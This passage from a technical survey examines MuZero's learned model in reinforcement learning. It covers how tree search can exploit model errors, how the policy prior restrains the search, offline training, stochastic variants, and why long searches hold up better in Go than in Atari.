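PETS, trained on the same recordings, wouldn't learn the reward for jumping either. But it predicts a description of the next state, so it can't merge A and B if they look different. The models in its ensemble might also predict different results for a jump, whereas MuZero has a single model and no measure of its uncertainty.

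### What MuZero gives up by not predicting states

The three methods use their models differently as well as training them differently:

| Method | Training target for the model | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| PETS | Next state | Scoring action sequences |
| MBPO | Next state and reward | Generating simulated transitions |
| MuZero | Reward, value and search policy | Tree search |

Chua and colleagues point out that a model of the dynamics alone does not depend on the reward, so an agent can reuse it for new tasks in the same environment. MuZero's model is harder to reuse. MOPO could reuse its half-cheetah running data for jumping because its model predicted the whole state. Training a model only to predict the value of running would do little to make it track the robot's height.

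Predicting only rewards, values and policies also gives the network less to learn from. Janner and colleagues warned that earlier methods that left intermediate predictions unconstrained might need more data because they gave up the extra supervision on those predictions. MuZero used 20 billion frames per game in its main Atari test. A later version, EfficientZero, restores some of the supervision. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, it adds a loss on the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the next real observation.

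MuZero's type of model also seems poorly suited to generating training data the way MBPO does. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Muesli, a DeepMind agent that trains its model in a similar way. Muesli normally trains its value function only at latent states that correspond to situations the agent actually reached. When the researchers also trained the value function on simulated rollouts, performance consistently got worse on the puzzle game Sokoban and five Atari games. By contrast, agents with models that predict observations had already learned Atari games successfully from simulated experience.

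Letting the simulated rollouts update the model as well as the value function instead made learning faster in five of the six games. The rollouts were therefore usable, and the problem was treating the model as a fixed source of correct training data.

When the environment is random, a squared-error loss on value can also favour a model that predicts states that never occur. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A deterministic model that predicts a state worth 5 has an average squared error of 25. A stochastic model that correctly draws each state half the time has an average squared error of 50, because its draw differs from the real outcome half the time.

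Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analyse this bias in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. The original MuZero avoids it by using a deterministic model. They prove that such a model can still give correct values one step ahead in a stochastic environment. They also derive a corrected loss for stochastic models, which improved performance in some environments but not others.

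### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although AlphaZero had the true rules. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. The best earlier method, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games.

The search was important for training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced it with a standard model-free method in Ms. Pac-Man, keeping the network the same size, the agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. Agents that used more simulations per move during training also improved faster. Even six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy.

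The more direct test for model exploitation is to take a fully trained agent and let it search for longer than it did in training:

| | Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Search length in training | 800 simulations, about 0.1 seconds | 50 simulations |
| Effect of longer searches | Matched a perfect simulator up to 10 seconds | Improved up to about 100 simulations, then slipped slightly |

Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with AlphaZero in Go at the same thinking times. A search of 10 seconds is about 100 times as long as a search in training. If MuZero had been exploiting errors in its model, it should have fallen behind AlphaZero as the searches got longer, but it kept pace.

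A follow-up article, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), extends the range to 50 seconds. MuZero gained more than 1,000 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, almost as much as AlphaZero. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 1,000-point lead should win about 99.7% of games.

This is strong evidence that a planner can search a learned model heavily without exploiting it. The comparison mainly tests the learned model that MuZero uses in place of the rules, because AlphaZero also relies on a learned value function. Their curves could still match if both programs overrated the same kinds of position.

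Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go. With a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior, MuZero already performed well. Scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations, twice the number used in training, and then declined a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

The decline could be a mild case of model exploitation, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not compare the learned model with a perfect simulator in Atari, so some of the lost score may come from errors in the value function. They also did not report whether predicted returns rose while true returns fell. And since the scores are averages over all 57 games, small gains in most games could hide a large drop in a few.

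## MuZero without its policy prior or fresh data

MuZero has no ensemble and no uncertainty penalty, yet very long searches did little or no harm to its performance. Two parts of the method could explain this. The policy prior keeps the search close to actions the agent already favours, and fresh experience corrects the model wherever the agent goes. Researchers have tested MuZero with one or the other removed.

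### Accuracy away from the agent's own policy

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved every agent at several stages of training. All three environments were deterministic, so randomness in the environment could not explain a wrong prediction.

Their accuracy test leaves out the value network. Starting from a real state, they summed the discounted rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions and compared the total with the rewards that the same actions earned in the real environment. The model should be most accurate for the agent's own policy, because that policy collects the training data. For that policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but kept growing up to the longest horizon they tested, which was the number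 of steps the model simulates in training (ten, or five in Breakout). The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the policy became less random.

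A model's errors matter more on policies better than the current one than on absurd behaviour, where they may not matter much. He and colleagues therefore also tested each saved model on the same agent's policies from other stages of training. Every model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models had large errors on later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for two policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer.

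This limits which policies planning can find. If a model doesn't predict higher returns for a much better policy, searching the model for longer won't find that policy.

### Searching with a uniform prior

In their search test, He and colleagues replaced the prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability at every node of the tree. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts, so that the result would depend on the dynamics and not on learned values. The learned model gave these results:

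| Environment | Uniform prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked partly, after some training | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Did not beat the prior alone |

When the same searches used the true dynamics instead of the learned model, the search with a uniform prior reached a much higher return in Cart Pole and needed far fewer simulations. The search with the learned prior also improved on the prior alone by much more, in both Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Errors in the learned model had therefore limited the search in both tasks.

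On the learned model, the gap between the two priors did not close quickly with more simulations, as it would if the learned prior only saved time. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the gap was also wider than on the true dynamics. He and colleagues attribute this to the prior's second effect, keeping the search where the model is accurate. Early in training on Cart Pole, they found smaller value errors along the paths that the search simulated with the learned prior. The case is weaker in Breakout, where the gap was no wider on the learned model than on the true dynamics, so the prior must have helped in some other way as well.

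The test is demanding because random rollouts consist largely of actions the agent would seldom take. The networks for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were also very small, with layers of 16 and 64 units. He and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the failures do not all prove model exploitation. A search would fail just as badly on a model with uninformative predictions as on one that overrated bad plans.

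### How the prior restrains the search

The restraint comes from the selection score's exploration bonus, which is proportional to the prior. After 800 visits to a state, an untried action has a bonus of about 0.04 if its prior is 0.001, and about 9 if its prior is 0.25, which is what a uniform prior gives each of Lunar Lander's four actions.

A bonus of 9 outweighs any average result, which is at most 1, so the search would have tried that action long before. The action with a bonus of 0.04 stays untried unless the average results of all the other actions are close to 0. If the best alternative has an average result of 0.6, the search runs roughly 55,000 simulations before it tries the unlikely action once.

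Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, describe the prior's influence as a penalty. Let y(a) be the share of visits that action a receives, π₀(a) its prior and Q(a) its average result. They show that each simulation goes to the action whose extra visit would most quickly raise

Σ Q(a)·y(a) − λ · Σ π₀(a) · ln[π₀(a)/y(a)].

The first sum is the average result under the visit shares. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the visit shares, which penalizes departures from the prior. The penalty's strength is λ = c√N/(N + A), where N is the number of visits, A is the number of actions and c is the exploration factor in the selection score. With two actions, λ falls from about 0.17 after 50 visits to about 0.05 after 800. A longer search therefore relies more on the model's predictions and less on the prior.

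The penalty provides only weak protection against overestimated values. Suppose a familiar action has a prior of 0.999 and a value of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a prior of 0.001 but a mistaken value of 1. After 800 visits, the formula's optimum gives the unfamiliar action about 91% of the visits. The real search gives it none, because an untried action is assigned a value of 0 and its bonus is too small to get it tried. Most of the protection in this example comes from the search never trying the action. Once the search has tried it and obtained the mistaken value, the penalty does little to limit further visits.

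The search can also miss good actions for the same reason. Grill and colleagues point out that training improves the prior only for actions that the search has tried at least once, so the search may never try an excellent action with a very low prior. MuZero reduces this problem during training by adding random noise to the prior at the current state. The noise also leads the search to try some overrated actions, but the agent may then take them in the real environment and learn from the result.

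### How much planning contributes

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured what search adds at each point where MuZero uses it. The eight tasks were two Atari games, three control tasks, the puzzle game Sokoban, the maze game Minipacman, and Go on a 9×9 board. In the table, 0% is an untrained agent's performance and 100% is full MuZero's.

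| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looks one step ahead to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it supplies better targets and more useful experience. Most of the trained agents did not need search at test time, but without it, the agents for Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) and Go reached only 33% and 56% of full MuZero's score, respectively.

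Hamrick and colleagues' agents still learned reasonable policies for Sokoban and Go when the search was limited to two steps ahead during training, although deeper trees helped in both. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the agent worse. Model errors compound little over two steps, which may be why a model as inaccurate as those He and colleagues studied can still be useful.

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per decision, at least 12 times as many as in training, on every task except Go. The median score fell 4.7 percentage points below normal. When the true simulator replaced the learned model, the median score was only about 2 points above normal, so a better model would have helped little on most of these tasks.

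They then tried a breadth-first search, which explores every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignored the prior and kept the highest value it found instead of an average. Performance collapsed with any amount of it, even on the true simulator, where the value function was the only learned part in use. In Sokoban, evaluating each of the five possible moves once and choosing the highest-valued one was much worse than following the prior.

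The learned value function must therefore be unreliable for unlikely actions too. He et al. had found that errors in the dynamics were enough to spoil a search unconstrained by the policy prior, even with the value function removed, and Hamrick et al. found that errors in the value function were enough even when the dynamics were error-free. The prior limits the search's exposure to both kinds of error.

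Even with the prior, a long search can hurt performance in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Scores with the learned model improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply, whereas scores with the true simulator began to decline only at 3,125. Model errors probably explain the earlier drop. The later decline must come from the value function and the prior, the only learned parts of that search.

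### Two paths through latent space

MuZero's loss does not require a predicted latent state to match the one the agent computes when it reaches the same situation. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) plotted the effects, mainly for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used latent states of only four numbers, which they could reduce to three dimensions and draw.

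For one successful episode, they plotted the latent states that the representation function computed from the real observations, along with those that the dynamics function predicted from the first observation and the sequence of actions. The two paths should have described the same events, but the predicted path diverged and ran through a quite different region of latent space. This happened repeatedly in other experiments.

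MuZero trains its value and policy predictions on both kinds of latent state, so they can be correct in both regions despite the divergence. The agent does lose some generalisation, because what it learns in one region may not carry over to the other.

De Vries and colleagues also "blindfolded" agents on Mountain Car by showing them the real state only at intervals, so that they had to rely on their own predicted states in between. All of the agents still solved the task with ten steps between observations, although they had trained on three-step predictions. The result comes from a single run of each version. The agents were also following their own policies, and He and colleagues found that the model is most accurate for those.

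Penalizing the distance between the two paths sped up learning on Mountain Car but did not help on Cart Pole. Hamrick and colleagues tried something similar by also training MuZero to reconstruct its observations. This made the model slightly more accurate but did not change the overall pattern of their results. Diverging latent states are therefore unlikely to be the main reason MuZero's model fails on unfamiliar actions.

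### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero without fresh data. Their agent, MuZero Unplugged, runs a new search from each recorded state with the latest version of its networks. The new search results and the recorded rewards supply the training targets, as in ordinary MuZero. Unlike MOPO and MOReL, MuZero Unplugged does not penalize uncertainty.

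MuZero Unplugged learned to play 46 Atari games from recorded data, using 200 million frames per game from DQN, an older model-free agent. On a scale where 100% is DQN's performance, its median score was 265%, compared with 156% for the best model-free offline method tested and 54% for imitating the recorded actions. It fell slightly short of DQN in only two games. A learned model can evidently support a great deal of offline planning without an explicit penalty, at least with this much data.

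Results varied more across nine control tasks with much smaller datasets. MuZero Unplugged had the highest average score, but on a cart-and-pole task with only 40 recorded episodes, its score peaked at 594 out of 1,000 during training and ended at 343. Two model-free methods scored above 850 on that task. Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting of the model and the value function. Without tests in the real environment, it would have been hard to know when to stop training.

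The prior gives less protection offline. It restrains each search, but training then moves the prior towards the search results, which depend on the model. If the search tries an unrecorded action and the model overestimates its value, training raises the action's prior, the next search tries it more often, and no real attempt corrects the mistake. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the related criticism that nothing in MuZero Unplugged's loss keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

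Their alternative, ROSMO, looks only one step ahead. For each action, the model predicts a reward r and a next state s′, and the policy trains towards the target

p(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp[r + γv(s′) − v(s)],

where v is the learned value function. An action becomes more likely if its predicted outcome is better than the current state's value. A second term in the loss trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, but only those that the model rates as better than average.

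On 12 Atari games, ROSMO scored 194% of the data-collecting agent's performance and MuZero Unplugged scored 151%, averaged over the middle half of the results. ROSMO reached 150% after one hour of training, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. ROSMO was also less sensitive to small datasets and to randomness. On Catch, a simple game with a best score of 1, Liu and colleagues recorded data in which random actions replaced half of the agent's choices. With this noise, MuZero Unplugged's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.40, while ROSMO's dropped from 1.0 to 0.92.

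The Atari comparison doesn't isolate search depth, because ROSMO also has the imitation term. Removing that term on Ms. Pac-Man made the results worse, especially with little data. Liu and colleagues also used their own scaled-down version of MuZero Unplugged. Their clearest evidence about depth is a test on small tasks that changed only the search in MuZero Unplugged. MuZero Unplugged performed poorly with many simulations and a deep tree, and limiting the depth removed much of the problem. Most of the online agents that Hamrick and colleagues studied tolerated deep trees during training, perhaps because new experience kept correcting their estimates.

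### Is the model mainly a better representation?

He and colleagues suggest that MuZero's success may come less from planning than from how learning a model shapes its networks. Learning to predict several steps ahead could give the agent a better internal representation of each situation, and so better values and policies, even if the model evaluates unfamiliar plans poorly. If so, MuZero could benefit from its model without relying on it for plans far from the training data, and would have fewer errors to exploit.

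An experiment by Schrittwieser and colleagues partly supports this. They trained several versions of the offline Atari agent and tested each with three ways of choosing actions. The table shows median scores over the 46 games, on the same scale as before.

| How the agent chooses actions | Policy imitates the data, one-step model | Policy imitates the data, five-step model | Policy learns from search, five-step model |
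|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 61% | 54% | 203% |
| Highest value one step ahead | 105% | 159% | 240% |
| Tree search | 137% | 170% | 265% |

The middle row best supports the suggestion. Training the model to predict five steps instead of one raised the score from 105% to 159%, even though the agent still looked only one step ahead when choosing actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues also think the longer predictions improved the network's representation, though they did not measure this directly.

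Planning also matters. In the last column, the same trained network scored 203% when it followed its policy and 265% when it searched. Where the policy only imitated the data, the five-step model raised the score from 54% to 170%, but looking one step ahead accounted for nearly all of that gain.

Hamrick and colleagues' results also suggest that representation is not the whole explanation. The variants scoring 68.5% and 90.3% both trained their models to predict five steps and computed their targets by tree search. They differed only in whether the search also chose the agent's actions during training. The weakest variant trained its model to predict only one step, so some of its disadvantage may have come from a poorer representation.

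Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tried to separate the two effects on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They compared MuZero with one version that had no model and another that trained a model but did not plan with it. They conclude that planning itself improves performance on unseen levels, and that extra training to improve the representation helps further.

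## Why MuZero's search holds up better in board games

In Go, MuZero's very long searches performed as well as searches with a perfect simulator, but in Atari, searching longer soon stopped helping. MuZero runs the same search in both, with the same kind of policy prior and a steady supply of fresh data, so the prior and the data can't explain this difference on their own.

The type of game must matter, but Go differs from an Atari game in several ways. It has no chance or hidden information, the only reward comes at the end, and a second player is trying to win. Checking what the learned model predicts in each kind of game could help narrow down which of these differences matter.

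### Turning latent states back into pictures

A latent state is a block of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it describes the right position. To make these states readable, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder, a network trained to turn a latent state back into a board or screen. They trained five agents, one each for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder had little effect on how well the agents played.

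To measure drift, they encoded one real position from a recorded game, applied the dynamics function to the moves that followed, and decoded the result. In the board games, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few steps but blurry by step 20. The decoded Atari screens were worse, with blurred scores, paddles, ghosts and balls, and errors that accumulated with each step. This happened even though the Atari training loss weighted the decoder 25 times as heavily as in the board games and included a term that pulled each predicted latent state towards the one computed from the real screen.

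The difference between board games and Atari was largest over whole games. Guei and colleagues compressed each decoded image to a few numbers and plotted every game as a path. In Go and Gomoku, the path predicted from the opening position alone stayed close to the real one until the end. In Atari, the predicted path matched the real one only if the model restarted from a real screen five steps earlier, which is as far ahead as the model predicts in training.

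A blurry decoded image doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't draw the ball even from a latent state computed directly from the real screen. Yet the agent averaged 359 points (random play averages about 2), which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. The ball covers very few of the screen's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. The conclusion that errors grow more slowly in board games is based on these decoded images, so it may partly reflect how hard the screens are to draw.

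In Gomoku, the search tree contained moves onto occupied points and moves made after a player had already won. The boards decoded from these states were blurry, but the value predictions were more reliable. In one case White completed five in a row after Black had won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the value predictions stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. Larger searches reach more of these impossible positions, so their performance depends partly on how accurate the values are there.

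### What "correcting errors" means

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because planning corrects the errors. They claim that the search ranks moves by averages over many predicted values, and that the errors in those values partly cancel. The search doesn't repair the latent states themselves, and it has no access to the real game while it runs.

This was tested on recorded games by averaging the network's value estimates over N consecutive real positions, for N = 1, 15 and 30. Each average was then compared with the average of the estimates the model gave when it had to predict those positions instead of observing them.

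In Go, the gap was much smaller when averaged over 15 or 30 positions than for a single position, probably because the model overestimated some positions and underestimated others. In Gomoku, the gap levelled off at around 0.2. Averaging made no real difference in Pong, where the errors stayed within limits but were consistently in one direction.

As with an ensemble, averaging can't remove an error that all the values share. Such an error does no harm if it applies equally to every move. Guei and colleagues write the average result of move i as

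X̄ᵢ = μᵢ + Δᵢ,

where μᵢ is the move's true value and Δᵢ is the average error of the values below it in the tree. If every Δᵢ shrinks to zero, a long enough search finds the best move. But suppose the best move is worth 0.1 more than its rival, and the model overrates the rival by 0.2. The rival then has the higher average however long the search runs.

The test also leaves out the part of planning that causes model exploitation, because it follows moves the agents played rather than moves a search picked for their high predicted values. It also treats the network's own value estimate for the real position as correct, so it can't detect errors in that estimate.

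### Longer searches in five games

Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations per move. Their agents had trained with only 16 in the board games and 18 in Atari.

| Game | Effect of larger searches |
|---|---|
| Go and Gomoku | Stronger play |
| Pong | No change, with the score already near its maximum |
| Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man | Worse play once the search reached thousands of simulations |

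Much smaller networks trained on a single machine showed the same pattern as the original MuZero results. The Atari agents were still fairly robust to searching with thousands of simulations, more than 50 times the number they used in training.

Part of the difference may come from the shape of the search tree. Searches in Go and Gomoku needed 400 simulations to reach an average depth of 15 steps and more than 10,000 to reach 30. Searches in Pong reached 15 steps with 50 simulations and 30 with a little over 400. An Atari search has few actions to choose from, so it goes deep quickly, while a Go search uses most of its simulations on alternative moves. The same number of simulations therefore takes an Atari model much further beyond the five steps it trained on.

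Guei and colleagues suspect that accumulated value errors caused the drop in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. They didn't replace the learned model with the real game in this test, so they can't separate errors in the dynamics from errors in the value function.

### How a deterministic model mistakes luck for skill

Games of chance offer a natural experiment because MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action, which leads to a subtle error. Suppose an agent can take a sure 6 points or open a box. Half the boxes hold a prize and half hold a trap, and the agent sees which before deciding whether to reach in. Reaching in earns 10 points if the box holds a prize and loses 10 if it holds a trap. Walking away earns nothing. The best strategy after opening a box is to reach in only for a prize, so opening one is worth 5 points on average, which is less than the sure 6.

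Suppose we train a deterministic model on this agent's experience. Whenever the agent opened a box and reached in, it earned 10, because it never reached into a trap. The model's only inputs are the starting situation and the actions, so it predicts 10 for "open, then reach in". Its estimate for opening alone is still correct, at 5. But as the search continues, it selects reaching in more often, and the average for opening rises above 6, so more search leads to the worse choice even though every prediction matches the data.

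*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this problem. The remedy is to let the plan depend on what chance has revealed:

value of opening = Σ_z p(z) · Σ_a ψ(a|z) · V(z, a),

where z is what the agent finds, p(z) its probability, ψ the planned policy and V the value of taking action a after finding z. For the box, this gives ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5.

MuZero did surprisingly well on random environments in that paper, even with a deterministic model. This is partly because its estimate for the first action is correct, which makes the search less likely to enter a bad branch. MuZero also observes the real outcome before choosing its next action, so it follows a mistaken plan for only one step.

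### Stochastic MuZero in 2048 and backgammon

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) gave MuZero a model that can represent chance. Stochastic MuZero makes each prediction in two steps. It first predicts the afterstate, which is the situation after the agent acts but before the chance event. In backgammon, that is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. The model then predicts the probability of each chance outcome and the state that follows it.

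The search tree alternates between the agent's actions and chance events. The search picks actions by the usual score, but it samples chance outcomes according to their predicted probabilities, so it can no longer select the outcomes that favor the agent.

Nobody tells the model what the possible outcomes are. During training, an extra network called an encoder looks at the observation that really followed and assigns it one code from a fixed list. The model learns to predict that code in advance. Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post of the same title, gives the loss that is added to MuZero's own:

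Σ ℓ^Q(zₜ₊ₖ, Qₖ) + Σ ℓ^σ(cₜ₊ₖ₊₁, σₖ) + β · Σ ‖cₜ₊ₖ₊₁ − cᵉₜ₊ₖ₊₁‖².

The loss terms train the value of the afterstate (Q), train the predicted probabilities of the codes (σ), and keep the encoder's raw output (cᵉ) close to the code it selects (c). With this training, the model learned 21 outcomes in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one outcome in Go.

In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge them, and a random new tile appears after every move. HyperAI's summary of the paper lists these average scores:

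| Agent | Average score in 2048 |
|---|---|
| MuZero, deterministic model | 300,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero | 500,000 |
| AlphaZero with the true rules | 500,000 |

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts Stochastic MuZero slightly higher, at about 510,000. So the deterministic model hurt MuZero's performance considerably, but it was still quite useful. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of tree-search agents, found a smaller advantage for Stochastic MuZero. When the new tile could take any of five values instead of two, Stochastic MuZero's performance also began to suffer.

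In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero became stronger with more simulations and beat the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a leading backgammon program, which examines several million positions per move. Schrittwieser's discussion of backgammon doesn't cover the deterministic version of MuZero, so 2048 is the better test of how much a deterministic model hurts performance. In Go, Stochastic MuZero played as well as ordinary MuZero.

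These results show that a learned model can support long searches in a game of chance, but not whether the deterministic model's score in 2048 fell as its searches got longer.

### Chess with the opponent's moves left out

In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of longer searches on two versions of MuZero that modeled chess differently. They trained MuZero on about 3.5 million human chess games and played it against Stockfish, a strong chess program. One version planned with both players' moves, as usual. The other planned only with its own moves and treated the opponent's replies as part of the environment.

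The version that didn't see the opponent's moves was far weaker, and it got worse with more simulations. Tripling its training didn't help. Ozair and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to account for the unseen replies. This is probably another case of the box problem, since a player usually gets to capture a queen only after the opponent has blundered, and a model that never sees the blunder may predict that the capture is available even when the opponent hasn't blundered.

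They then gave the model codes for the opponent's replies, much like the chance outcomes in Stochastic MuZero. At the opponent's turn, the search picks the code k with the highest

Q̂(s, k) + P(k|s) · U(s, k),

where P is the predicted probability of the code and U shrinks as visits to it accumulate. Setting Q̂ to zero makes the opponent neutral, so replies turn up about as often as they did in the human games. Setting Q̂ to minus the agent's own value makes the opponent hostile, and the search looks for the most damaging reply.

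In Ozair and colleagues' chess experiments, the agent played as well as the version that saw both players' moves when its search assumed a hostile opponent. It was weaker when the search assumed a neutral one, and extra simulations didn't seem to help. Ozair and colleagues suggest that this is because a neutral search plans for the average human player in the data, who is much weaker than Stockfish.

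This is the most informative experiment of the group because the rules of chess and the recorded games were the same throughout. It suggests that longer searches become harmful when they leave out the opponent's replies, and that the search also has to assume those replies will be good. But the experiment was offline, so no new games could correct the model.

### Weighing the explanations

One possible explanation is that board games have **deterministic, fully observed rules**. The results from 2048 and chess support this, but the standard Atari simulator is deterministic too. Schrittwieser and colleagues made Atari random by sometimes repeating the previous action in place of the chosen one, and MuZero's scores hardly changed. The environments in which search failed without the prior were also deterministic.

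Hidden information may matter more. Hamrick and colleagues point out that a few frames of Ms. Pac-Man don't reveal when the ghosts will turn from edible to dangerous. Antonoglou and colleagues add that an environment can be so complex that it appears random to a limited agent. A network of reasonable size can predict what comes next from its input in Go but often can't on a busy Atari screen, and that difference is probably what matters.

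In board games, the only reward comes at the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out reward prediction and the search compares only value estimates. No estimate should exceed the value of a guaranteed win. In Atari, a plan 15 steps deep adds up 15 predicted rewards and a value, each of which can reach about 58,700 points in MuZero's number format. One wildly wrong prediction also distorts the rest of the search, because MuZero rescales all values by the lowest and highest in the tree. If two moves are worth 10 and 11 and these are the lowest and highest values, the difference between them fills the whole scale. If another branch then gets a false value of 100, that difference shrinks to about 1% of the scale.

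However, merges in 2048 earn points throughout the game, and Stochastic MuZero still matched AlphaZero there. None of these experiments varied the timing of rewards within the same game, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

MuZero's search takes a few steps in the learned model and then uses a value estimate. Stopping early limits compounding errors, as in MBPO, and He and colleagues removed this protection when they tested unrestrained search. MuZero also stops early in Atari, so early stopping can explain the difference between Atari and board games only to the extent that Atari searches get deep sooner.

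MuZero's search averages value estimates over many visits in both Go and Atari. The errors seem to cancel better in Go, which depends on the model's errors rather than on the averaging.

When an agent plans alone, every choice in the tree favours outcomes that the model overestimates. In a board game, the opponent's choices favour outcomes that the model underestimates for the agent, so the two biases counteract each other. Suppose every position has a true value of 0 and the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the best of 100 two-move plans, with ten options at each move, predicts a return of about 2.5. If an opponent chooses the second move, the predicted return is about −0.7. MuZero's averaging weakens both effects but doesn't reverse them.

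The protection fails if the model is also wrong about the opponent's replies. The simulated opponent uses the same networks as the agent, so if those networks overrate a type of position for one side, the opponent won't find the refutation either.

The amount of data an agent generates through its own search is unlikely to be the main reason MuZero's search holds up better in board games, because the small agents that Guei and colleagues trained showed the same contrast between Go and Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games for each board game, compared with 32 for each Atari game, but an Atari agent's 20 billion frames still amount to more than ten years of continuous play.

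Even in tic-tac-toe, the range of positions in the training data matters more than the amount of data. In *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, Unverzagt (2023) trained a version of MuZero on tic-tac-toe and tested it on every decision that can arise in the game. After 1,000 rounds of training, it still made about 340 bad decisions. Most were in positions that good players rarely reach, so the agent had little experience of them. In one example, the model gave a high value to a losing move.

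Unverzagt then had the agent begin each training game with more random moves and switch to normal play at a random point. The value function learned only from the part after the switch, so the random moves didn't distort its estimates. The average number of bad decisions fell to 0.8. Tic-tac-toe has deterministic rules, a single final reward and an opponent in the search tree, but these features didn't protect the agent in positions it hadn't practised.

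Accurate rules don't solve this problem either. Unverzagt started from the discovery that an amateur-level strategy can beat KataGo, a very strong Go program of the AlphaZero type. The strategy steers KataGo into positions that never occur in its self-play games, and its value estimates for those positions are poor.

### The same features in PETS and MBPO

PETS and MBPO help to sort the explanations, because they share some of these features and lack others:

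| Feature | MuZero, board games | MuZero, Atari | PETS | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or hidden information | None | Some hidden information | Hardly any in the usual tasks | Hardly any in the usual tasks |
| Rewards before the end | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value estimate after the last model step | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is averaged | Values over visits | Values over visits | 20 rollouts per plan | Many simulated transitions, through the critic |
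| Opponent in the plan | Yes | No | No | No |
| Real experience | At least a million games | 20 billion frames | Under 100 trials | 300,000 steps on Ant |

Only the single final reward and the opponent set the board games apart from all three other cases. The chess experiment is direct evidence for the opponent's role, but there is only an argument for the reward's. Predictable rules seem necessary for long searches with a deterministic model but not sufficient, since planners still exploit models of the usual PETS and MBPO tasks, which are almost deterministic.

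Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the games differ in at least one other way that isn't in the table. Looking ahead helps far more in Go than in most Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man throughout training. A model error that slightly weakens play could therefore go unnoticed in Go, where search helps so much, and still show up as a decline in Atari. The comparison with AlphaZero partly counters this explanation, since AlphaZero searches with a perfect simulator and would have outperformed MuZero if the model's errors had weakened play much.

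### The missing test on a board-game model

The clearest failures of unrestrained search come from Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, in experiments by He and colleagues that didn't include a board game. Guei and colleagues did test board games, but kept the learned prior in every search. Their results can't show whether a Go model is accurate for moves the agent would never consider, or whether the prior keeps the search away from those moves.

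The breadth-first search that Hamrick and colleagues tried comes closest in design, and their tasks included 9×9 Go. But that search also relies on the learned value function, so a failure could come from the value function rather than the learned dynamics.

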